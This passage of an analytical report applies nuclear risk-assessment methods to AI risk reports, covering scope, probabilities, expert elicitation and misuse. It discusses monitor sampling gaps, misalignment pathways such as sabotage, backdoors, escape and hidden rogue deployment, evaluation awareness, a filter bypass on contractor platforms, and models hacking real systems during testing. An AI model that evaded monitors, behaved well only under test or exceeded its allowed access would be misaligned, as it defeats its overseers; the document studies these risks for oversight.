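Without numbers, a reviewer can still look for missing scenarios, check whether the safeguards exist as described, and test whether the conclusion follows from the claims, as Mowshowitz did. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined part of the February report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

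The argument for requiring numerical risk estimates is that verbal ones are too hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage does not change, something is clearly wrong with the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether an AI model has crossed them. Mowshowitz doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which a regulator instead limits, in percentage points, how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

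The argument against requiring a total risk figure is that it would suggest knowledge nobody has. Murray and colleagues accept that the scarcity of data on harm from AI makes their models hard to validate. On automated research, Anthropic reports that its staff have not reached a consensus on a specific likelihood. The Reactor Safety Study had far better data, and the NRC still had to disown the study's overall risk figure. Requiring a total would also give developers a reason to adjust their assumptions until it came out low. The cybersecurity commentary on the August report describes the risk labels as the least interesting part and the accounts of specific incidents as the most useful.

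These objections apply much more strongly to the total than to the steps that lead to it. For example, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would need several attempts to cause serious harm, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. The company publishes its monitors' sampling rates for internal traffic, which are 25 percent for some potentially consequential actions by coding agents and 0.2 percent for some other traffic in which models use tools. If a model makes ten attempts and the monitors recognise every attempt they sample, the chance of catching at least one is 94 percent at the higher rate and 2 percent at the lower. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

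A reviewer could therefore reasonably require a range for each step that a developer's conclusion depends on, even where an overall probability would be little more than a guess. For misuse, the developer could also supply an overall estimate, because attackers, attempts and damage can in principle be counted. For misalignment, the evidence may be too weak to support a range narrower than a factor of ten, but the developer should still define in advance what "low" means, so that it cannot use the same word for a larger risk in its next report.

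## Setting initiating events, system boundaries and end states

A range for each step is of little use if the risk model leaves out important steps. A reviewer therefore starts by checking which events the analysis begins from, which people, software and activities it includes, and which outcomes the developer counts as harm.

### How a nuclear PRA sets its scope

The NRC expects analysts to list the initiating events that have happened at the plant and those that reasonably could. To identify possible events, analysts typically consider what would happen if each plant system failed, and compare the results with lists from similar plants.

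Analysts also sort events by cause. A hazard is a category of similar challenges, such as pipe breaks that drain the cooling water. A hazard group is a set of hazards that analysts can treat with the same methods and data. Pipe breaks belong to the "internal events" group, while earthquakes and internal fires each have their own group. The NRC publishes a list of further hazards for analysts to consider, so that they don't overlook any.

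Grouping similar events keeps the number of event trees manageable. A storm and a substation fire can share one tree if both cut the plant off from the grid. The NRC notes that the usual cut-off for screening out minor hazards, 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents per year, may be too high for new designs whose total risk is below that. Hazards that are screened out can also add up. For illustration, twenty of them at 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year each would contribute 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year, more than the total core-damage frequency in the earlier grid-failure example.

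An event that would be harmless at other times can be dangerous during a shutdown, when some safety equipment may be disassembled for maintenance. Analysts therefore divide the year into plant operating states, chosen so that the plant would respond to a given event the same way throughout each state. They define the states by characteristics such as power level, coolant temperature and which equipment works, and estimate the share of time the plant spends in each.

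### The AI counterpart

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, because most harm depends on more than the model. The table applies this to three cases. Its entries are illustrative, and a real analysis would have many more.

| | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | A group starts an attack with AI help; someone steals a capable model | A group starts work on a weapon with AI help; a laboratory using AI advice has an accident | An AI agent starts acting against its developer's intent; an insider trains a model to misbehave |
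| Weights | Stolen or openly released copies | Copies without safeguards | Copies running outside the developer's control |
| Tools | Code execution, internet access | Literature search, biological design software | Passwords, code repositories, computing clusters |
| Safeguards | Filters, account bans | Filters, vetting of users | Isolated test environments, monitoring |
| Internal use | Hacking tests with reduced safeguards | Staff and contractors with unfiltered access | Agents that write code or help train other models |
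| Users | Customers, holders of stolen accounts | Customers, approved researchers | Staff who give agents tasks and permissions |
| Society's defences | Software updates, backups | Screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance, vaccines | Other organisations' security, the ability to shut down computers |
| Intermediate end state | An attacker controls a critical system | Someone possesses a usable weapon | Agents operate without human knowledge |
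| Final end state | Deaths, injuries, financial loss | Deaths, injuries | Deaths, financial loss, lasting loss of human control |

For misuse, the initiating event is usually a person's decision rather than a physical failure such as a pipe break, and that decision can depend on the safeguards themselves. The definition of the event also determines what the analyst has to count. For new biological weapons, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic's August risk report estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance that each threat actor makes an attempt and a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds. It puts the chance that a successful weapon is then used, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. The highest values multiply to 1 in 500 per actor. The report's highest overall estimate is 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce. Thirty actors would raise it to about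 1 in 17, so a reviewer should ask which actors the developer counted.

### Which outcomes to count

SB 53's threshold is an obvious candidate for a final end state. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The threshold is the same for every developer, and investigators could usually establish afterwards whether an incident had crossed it. The NRC has been less precise about the "large release frequency" that applicants report for new reactor designs, because its staff have never defined a large release and refer applicants to earlier approved applications.

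If the SB 53 threshold were the only end state, however, the analysis would leave out the combined harm from smaller incidents and treat all incidents above the threshold alike. Suppose criminals carry out 500 separate AI-assisted attacks in a year, each costing $2.5 million. The damage totals $1.25 billion, but none of the attacks counts because each is far below the threshold. An attack that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills millions, meanwhile, each count as one incident. A reviewer could ask for the expected total harm per year alongside the number of incidents, and for separate frequencies of incidents above thresholds such as 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. For misuse, the developer also has to estimate how many such incidents would happen without AI, since only the difference is uplift.

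Catastrophes on this scale are so rare that an intermediate end state would be valuable. Core damage works well as one because nearly every reactor accident that could seriously harm the public reaches it first, and engineers can define it physically.

Possession of a usable weapon comes closest among the AI candidates, because nobody can carry out a biological attack without one. But a weapon, unlike a melted core, may go unnoticed, so a reviewer could seldom check the estimated frequency of possession against actual events. Control of a critical system is a weaker candidate for cyberattacks, because the consequences depend heavily on which system is controlled, and criminals can cause enormous losses through fraud and theft without controlling one.

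For loss of control, METR uses the term "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a minimal version as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge, and concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start one. This is a fairly concrete state, and investigators could look for it in computing records. But many routes to serious harm bypass it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum commentary, Anthropic's August report considers eight pathways:

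- widespread underperformance on safety research;
- targeted sabotage of that research;
- hidden backdoors in code;
- poisoned training data for future models;
- escape to outside computers;
- hidden operation inside the company;
- interference with other AI developers;
- interference with governments.

Only the escape and the hidden operation necessarily involve a rogue deployment. An agent could do any of the others during a task an employee had given it. A risk model that used rogue deployment as its end state would therefore need extra end states, such as corrupted safety research, to cover the rest.

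### Two boundaries that were too narrow

Anthropic's bioweapon filters had a gap on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A marker meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic later wrote that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

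In nuclear terms, the February analysis had missed an operating state. Such a state can matter even if it accounts for little of the traffic. Suppose that filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, that contractors send 1 percent of all requests without filters, and that dangerous requests are equally common in both groups. Out of every 10,000 dangerous requests, 9,900 come through the filtered product and 99 of them succeed. The other 100 come from contractors and all succeed, so 1 percent of the traffic accounts for about half the risk.

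A nuclear analyst would also have had a category for the cause, because the NRC expects the human reliability analysis to cover mistakes in normal operation that leave a safety system unavailable without anyone noticing. The marker was such a mistake. It was also a shared cause of failure, because it disabled both the barrier and the records that would have shown that the barrier was missing.

Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, but the February analysis was still as incomplete as it would have been if an attacker had found the gap. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of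 other, similar issues unknown to us".

The other case happened before any release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, chiefly a research model meant only for internal use, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A risk model whose boundary was the released product would have excluded this event, in effect setting its frequency to zero, however careful its other estimates were.

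Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Mowshowitz adds that a review prompted by the OpenAI incident found 141,006 cases in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation. In three of them, the models hacked real websites. That is only about one case in 47,000, but a developer that runs evaluations on this scale should expect such events.

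The Anthropic incidents took place in environments run by outside organisations, so a boundary around the developer's own computers would also exclude them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most internal use of AI agents and asking outside testers to commit to a set of safety practices.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew the boundary the other way, examining agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and leaving out customers' misuse of released products. This scope is sensible for a study of rogue deployment, but a reviewer would need to check for gaps and overlaps between the report's conclusion and a developer's estimate for misuse before combining them.

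### Scenarios missing from the list

Even if analysts redraw the system boundary after each surprise, their list of scenarios may still be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify and specify most failure modes in advance. General-purpose AI fits this assumption poorly because people use it for almost anything, in settings its developers never tested.

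The consequence for the total is simple. If the listed scenarios have frequencies f₁, f₂, … fₙ, the true frequency of the harm is

F = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ + u,

where u is the frequency of everything that is not on the list. Since u cannot be negative, the listed scenarios add up to a lower bound on F. This holds only if the individual estimates are not too high and no event appears in two scenarios. Overlap is a real danger, because existing catalogues of AI risks contain many overlapping entries. A developer that argues from a partial list to a "low" total has to say something about u.

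Nuclear analysts can divide a plant into pumps, valves and cables with known functions. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that modern AI systems cannot be divided this way, and that an AI system can itself find new ways to fail. Further training can also change its behaviour. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

The problem is less severe where every route to harm goes through the same few bottlenecks. Attackers may phrase a request in endless ways, but a weapon still requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. Mowshowitz is fairly open to the idea that analysts could list the pathways to biological and chemical weapons and check each one. He rejects this approach for misalignment because he doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out the rest. That distinction seems right, since lists of biological scenarios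 can come much closer to completeness than lists of what a misaligned agent might do.

#### Searching more systematically

One remedy is to start from features of the AI system instead of familiar attack scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues search the system's capabilities, knowledge and tools for hazards, and list the areas of society it could affect. For each entry, assessors ask what harm could follow if the system were very good at something or bad at it. They then consider how entries combine, tracing paths forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system.

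For instance, a model that writes good code might pose little danger until somebody gives it a password for a cloud account. A search by combinations should find this danger, which a search by single capabilities could miss. But combinations multiply quickly, and 40 entries produce 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. Their method models only the most relevant combinations of attacker, target and method of attack. Six types of attacker, eight of target and five of method give 240 combinations, so a developer that models nine of them has covered under 4 percent. Those nine may account for most of the risk, but the developer has to show why.

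Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes control as its starting point. The analyst names the losses to prevent and then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with which actions and on the basis of what feedback. For every control action, the analyst asks what happens if the controller

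- fails to take it when it is needed;
- takes it when it is harmful;
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

In an STPA of the contractor platforms, the control action is to block a dangerous request, and the feedback is the log of what the filters did. An analyst would have asked when the filter might fail to act and how the safety team would find out. The analyst would have found that the internal-use marker could keep the filter from acting and that the team would not find out. This is easy to see with hindsight, but an analyst who did not know about the platforms would not have included them in the control diagram. STPA is well suited to finding failures in which every component works as designed, but it produces no probabilities, so it can supply scenarios for a risk model but not replace it.

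#### Allowing for what the search misses

Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend an ample buffer for risks that nobody foresees. Anthropic's August report has a separate term for misalignment risk outside its eight pathways, which is better than leaving that risk out. But the report rates this term "low", and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument for that rating unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of pathways.

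Past surprises would be better evidence of how much the listed scenarios miss. Suppose a developer has recorded 20 incidents and near misses, six of which are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, gives a 6/20, or 30 percent, chance that the next incident will be of a new type. If severe incidents follow the same pattern, the listed scenarios account for only 70 percent of the total, and the developer should divide their sum by 0.7. The formula assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, but AI systems keep gaining abilities, so the true share of new types is probably higher. Minor incidents may also be a poor guide to catastrophic ones. Even so, reviewers can challenge a figure like this more easily than a rating of "low".

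Mowshowitz suggests another test, arguing that defences against eight listed pathways are little evidence of protection against unexpected ones if the developer designed them with those eight in mind. Machine-learning researchers avoid the same mistake by testing a model on data they kept out of its training. A reviewer could similarly count how many incidents since the previous risk report fit that report's list of scenarios.

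#### Limits that do not depend on the estimate

The NRC accepts a risk model with a missing part if the operator either shows by a cautious calculation that the part would not affect the decision, or narrows the request so that the part is irrelevant. The calculation is often possible for a flood, because the tanks and pipes hold a known amount of water, but an unlisted AI scenario has no comparable maximum. Narrowing the request is more practical for AI developers. A developer whose risk model leaves out internal agents might use it to support a release to customers, but not to support giving those agents access to the computers that train new models.

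Deterministic limits go further because they apply regardless of the calculated probability. A developer could prohibit internet access during hacking tests, or refuse to run any traffic without logs. Such rules can stop scenarios that nobody has imagined, because they restrict what the system can reach without requiring anyone to predict why it would try. They are the strongest protection against an incomplete list of scenarios, but only while they are in force. The 141,006 cases of unintended internet access show how easily a limit can fail unnoticed, so someone has to test each limit regularly.

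### Questions about scope

Before checking any probability, a reviewer should put these questions to the developer:

1. Through which channels can a person or a program send requests to the model, and which users, safeguards and logs does each channel have? Does the traffic in all the channels add up to the computing that the model actually used? A channel missing from the list should show up as unexplained use.
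2. Does the analysis cover training, testing, internal work and outside testers' systems, and at what point in a model's development does it begin?
3. How did the analysts find their initiating events, and did they check the list against incidents at other companies?
4. Which scenarios did they merge or drop, under what rule, and how much risk could the dropped ones carry together?
5. What counts as one incident, and what happens to harm that many small incidents cause?
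6. Which serious harms could occur without passing through the chosen intermediate end state?
7. How many incidents since the last report fit a scenario that was already on the list?
8. How large is the allowance for unlisted scenarios, and what evidence supports it?
9. Which limits apply regardless of the estimates, and who last tested them?
10. Which decisions should nobody base on this risk model, given what it leaves out?

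## Checking probabilities when there are no failure records

A reviewer who is satisfied with a risk model's scope still has to check its probabilities. Nuclear reviewers can usually trace a figure such as a generator's 3 percent chance of failing to a count of real failures. AI developers have few such counts, so a reviewer has to judge how well their other evidence supports the probabilities.

### Where nuclear probabilities come from

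American plants report equipment failures to a shared industry database, and Idaho National Laboratory uses the reports to calculate industry averages for the NRC. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) estimates how often pumps fail to start, how often maintenance takes equipment out of service, and how often initiating events occur. Most of the data cover 2006 to 2020, but many initiating events are so rare that the analysts had to use older records too. The NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* explains that plants have become more reliable since the 1980s, so older records would misrepresent today's equipment, but a very short period would not contain enough data. The NRC updates the averages every four or five years, according to its *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*.

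Analysts then use Bayesian updating to combine the industry average with the plant's own record. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) is the standard reference for this method. For equipment that either works or fails when needed, analysts express the industry average as a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it carries about as much weight as a record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* demands. To update it, analysts add the plant's failures to *a* and its successes to *b*.

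Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that industry data for a type of valve give a Beta(2, 398) distribution, with a mean of 2/400 = 0.005. One plant then records 1 failure in 100 demands, which updates the distribution to Beta(3, 497), with a mean of 3/500 = 0.006. The plant's own failure rate was twice the industry average, but the mean stays closer to the industry average because the industry data are weighted as 400 demands and the plant's as 100. Ten failures in 1,000 demands, which is the same rate, would have raised the mean to 12/1,400, or about 0.0086. A reviewer can see how much each source contributes to the result, and can ask whether the plant's valves resemble those in the industry data.

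Some events, such as the rupture of a plant's largest pipes, are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability from failure records. Analysts instead use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. In the Delphi method, each expert first answers alone and gives written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz write in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. They add that the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five plants used several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of parameters over several years.

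### What AI developers have instead

AI developers have four main kinds of evidence, and none of them is a count of failures in service.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether a model can do a certain kind of task | Who would try an attack, how often, and against what defences |
| Uplift studies | How much a model helps participants, compared with a group that lacks it | Highly skilled attackers, complete attacks, future models |
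| Incident reports | That a kind of harm has happened | Failed and undetected attempts, and often the part AI played |
| Expert judgement | A probability for something nobody has measured | Any independent check on that probability |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped to exploit them. As attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders cannot see, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline of what they would have achieved without it.

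A benchmark score depends on which tasks the designers chose, partly because they are hard and can be scored easily, so it is not the probability that an attack on a company succeeds. A failure rate is also a percentage of trials, but its trials are the demands that a component meets in service. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 55 percent on Cybench, or 22 of its 40 hacking exercises. If the designers had added ten easy exercises, the same model would have scored 32 out of 50, or 64 percent, without becoming any more dangerous. On BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws, the best result at the time was 12.5 percent.

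### What a test without failures shows

Tests of a safeguard often produce no failures at all. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. As with reactor-years without a core melt, this result rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. (At that rate, the chance of 1,000 refusals would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.) Even a 0.3 percent rate may be too high, because it would mean about 3,000 failures if users sent the model a million such requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

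A nuclear analyst whose plant has recorded no failures can start a Bayesian estimate from the industry average. Without a pooled record, an AI developer has to start from a conventional prior. Two common choices are Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5). After 1,000 trials without a failure, the first gives a mean failure rate of about 0.1 percent and the second gives half that. A reviewer should check that the developer's estimate does not depend on which prior it picked.

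The 0.3 percent bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 requests consist of 20 requests in 50 wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the test contains only 20 independent trials and the bound rises to about 14 percent.

The trials must also represent real use. Nuclear analysts face a mild version of this problem, since most of their data on equipment come from tests. In a real emergency a pump may have to stop and start again, and Ma and colleagues estimate such cases separately because the test data may not apply to them. Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave better in a test if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

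Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 trials show how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is about 3 percent, ten times the bound from all 1,000 trials. If it recognises every trial, the test sets no bound, and more trials of the same kind would not help. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and compare the test results with failure rates from monitored real use if the developer has them.

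### SaferAI's cyber study

The most extensive attempt so far to turn benchmark results into probabilities of harm is the cyber study by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI and other institutions. They built nine risk models:

- phishing by amateurs;
- data breaches;
- theft and resale of access to company networks;
- attacks that overload a website or service;
- ransomware against small companies;
- ransomware against large companies;
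- sabotage of small infrastructure facilities;
- sabotage of large infrastructure facilities;
- espionage by the most capable states.

All nine risk models follow SaferAI's six-step method. The baseline figures, for attackers without useful AI, come mostly from data that predate criminals' wide use of AI. Experts then estimated how each factor in a risk model would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

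Human experts did this for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi process. Each specialist had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the specialist's confidence that the true value lay between them. After the first round, the specialists discussed their differences in an online workshop and then answered again.

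For all nine models, the researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five security specialists with different backgrounds, in a single round. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. In eight of the nine models, the estimates of AI's effect therefore come from one language model.

#### Where human and simulated experts agreed

On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. They matched the human estimates much less closely on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where they were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was larger at every level of AI capability, in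 some cases more than ten times as large.

The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. The human estimates of total risk also gave more weight to extreme losses as AI capability rose. The simulated experts showed no such pattern and were most certain about AI at the level available in late 2025. They sometimes predicted less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they were told that a model able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier one.

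Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. SaferAI's earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked two human panels how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Agreement with one human panel is therefore only moderate evidence that an estimate is right.

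#### An apparent fall in risk

In seven of the nine models, late-2025 AI increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI reduced the expected damage. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

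Narrowing the range around a best guess can change the calculated risk, and a reviewer who looked only at the best guesses would miss this. For quantities, the researchers calculated the mean as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the best guess and b the highest. With illustrative values of 0, 10 and 100, the mean is about 23. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. The calculated risk then falls by more than half, although nobody has said that AI makes the attack less damaging.

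Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which stages of an attack AI helps most. That advice seems right, although the two reversals show that an artefact can distort comparisons as well as totals.

#### Repeating the elicitation

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware elicitation with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Again, the simulated experts were close to the human experts on probabilities and further away on counts. They also gave much lower figures for ransom payments than the human experts did. In the briefing, 30 percent of victims paid, and those who did paid an average of $550,000. The written reasoning showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from the product of these two figures, $165,000 per successful attack,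 although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that median at the highest level.

Simulated experts, which are language models told to imitate particular experts, were also tested on questions with known answers. A panel of them had to predict one AI system's hidden benchmark score from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. But the ranges the panels gave contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, so the ranges can be unreliable even when the predictions are good. Changing the language model made more difference than changing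 the expert it imitated, so a developer that uses this method should run it on several companies' models.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also objects that the method uses AI systems to judge the risks of AI systems. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much damage attackers could do with an AI model whose hacking ability was based partly on Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score. This may be harmless when the risk is ransomware, but a reviewer should not accept a model's estimate of how likely that same model is to deceive its developer.

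### Errors that move together

Even if every estimate is reasonable, the combined estimate can be wrong because the errors are related. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the analyst thinks each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, which gives a mean of 0.5. If the two uncertainties are independent, the mean probability that both steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if both probabilities depend on the same unknown, such as how good the AI model is at hacking, they are either both low or both high, and the mean is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9)/2 = 0.41.

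The gap widens with the number of steps. For five steps, the mean is about 0.03 if the uncertainties are independent and 0.30 if they move together.

If an analyst takes the failure rates of two valves from the same industry average and that average is too low, both estimates are too low, even if the valves fail for unrelated reasons. This correlated uncertainty differs from a shared cause of failure, such as the contaminated fuel that stops both generators. The nuclear standard requires modellers to account for correlated uncertainty when it significantly affects the result.

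Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considers this rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every correlation separately soon becomes impractical, since 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45. SaferAI's study partly addresses this by taking all the values in each simulated attack from the same expert, so that if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the simulation reflects it. This does not account for errors that all the experts share. The simplest check is to calculate the total twice, once with independent uncertainties and once with all of them moving together, and see whether the decision changes.

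### Reactors without an operating record

The nearest nuclear precedent for AI is the licensing of new kinds of reactor, such as those cooled by molten salt or gas instead of water. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) allows an applicant to submit a PRA of a plant that nobody has built. Inspectors cannot walk through such a plant, so analysts work from its design documents. They may use failure data from other plants and industries, but they must consider the conditions in which the new plant's equipment will work and state the uncertainty. For instance, a valve's record in water may be a poor guide to how long it will last in molten salt.

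The NRC issued this guide for a trial period that ended in May 2024, then reissued it in August 2026 with minimal changes for another three years of trial use. The reissue notice, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), explains that the remaining technical issues are best settled by testing the guide on real applications. An AI regulator could likewise publish provisional rules for risk models before it knows which methods work.

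The precedent is weaker for probabilities. A new reactor contains familiar types of pumps, valves and cables, and engineers can test many of them separately under the expected conditions. An AI model has no parts with failure records from earlier models. Its predecessors' behaviour is some evidence of how it will behave, but training can change that behaviour in unintended ways. A developer that uses an earlier model's record as its starting point should therefore give it less weight than a nuclear analyst would give the industry average.

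### What a reviewer can test

The first check is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much each uncertain input changes the result. In the earlier illustration of AI-assisted attacks, 60 groups caused $72 million of damage a year. If the number of groups could be from 30 to 200, annual damage ranges from $36 million to $240 million. If the success probability of the last stage could be from 0.3 to 0.5, annual damage ranges only from $54 million to $90 million. The reviewer should therefore ask for better evidence on the number of groups. A developer can also repeat the elicitation with different experts and see whether the same inputs still matter most. If they do, the risk model is consistent, though it could be wrong.

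For each important number, the reviewer should be able to find the evidence behind it, the exact question the experts answered, their reasons, and what new information would invalidate the number. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake about ransom payments only because they had a record of the reasoning. If a developer keeps only the final averages, such mistakes are almost impossible to find.

Experiments can validate parts of a risk model even if nobody can validate the whole. Suppose a risk model predicts that AI raises novices' success at one stage of an attack from 25 to 40 percent. The developer records the prediction and then runs a trial in which only half the participants can use the AI model. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so even a result that exactly matched the prediction would be compatible with no uplift.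 About 150 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the predicted 15-point increase. Such a trial tests one stage with one kind of attacker, so its result should replace only the matching estimate in the risk model.

Cybercrime is also common enough for backtesting, in which the reviewer compares a model's earlier predictions with what happened. The comparison will be rough because victims often keep attacks quiet, attackers seldom publicise their failures, and sources differ widely on the damage. If two sources differ by a factor of two on annual losses, the reviewer cannot tell whether AI increased the damage by 50 percent or tripled it, but could still reject a prediction that it would rise twentyfold. Backtesting is possible only for harms that happen often, and a ransomware model that passes gives no direct support to the same developer's estimates for biological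 weapons or loss of control.

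## Checking misuse estimates when attackers adapt

An attacker who meets a strong safeguard can look for a weaker one, so safeguards can change the success rates and the number of attacks in a misuse estimate. The nuclear system for reviewing risk models gives little guidance on this because it excludes deliberate attacks.

### How nuclear plants deal with sabotage

A nuclear PRA covers a technician who forgets to reopen a valve after maintenance, but not one who closes it to sabotage the plant. When the American Nuclear Society (2024) announced a new edition of the consensus PRA standard, it listed deliberate security threats, such as sabotage and terrorism, as the only hazards explicitly outside the standard's scope.

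Separate security rules deal with sabotage. The NRC defines a design basis threat, the attack a plant's security force must be able to defeat. The public part of the definition describes a well-trained, dedicated team that may have automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and help from an insider, and it also covers cyberattacks. The number of attackers is secret. Plants do not have to defend against attacks by an enemy state, because the NRC regards that as the government's job.

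The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests nuclear plants' defenses against attack with force-on-force exercises. A mock attack team tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop it. A 2005 law required the NRC to hold these exercises at each plant at least once every three years. If the attackers win, the plant has to fix the weakness they exploited. Nobody needs to estimate how often a real attack would happen.

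The NRC can leave sabotage out of PRAs because this second system covers it. An AI regulator that copied only the review of PRAs would have no way to check estimates of the risk from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### The dispute over risk models for terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied risk models to terrorism. A common formula multiplied threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). SaferAI's cyber models have much the same form.

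Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose attacks succeed 1 percent of the time against well-defended companies and 9 percent against poorly defended ones, and the two groups are the same size. Multiplying 1,000 attacks by the average success rate of 5 percent gives 50 successes. But if attackers aim 900 of the attacks at poorly defended companies, 82 succeed. Cox also argued that analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals instead of directly assigning probabilities to their actions.

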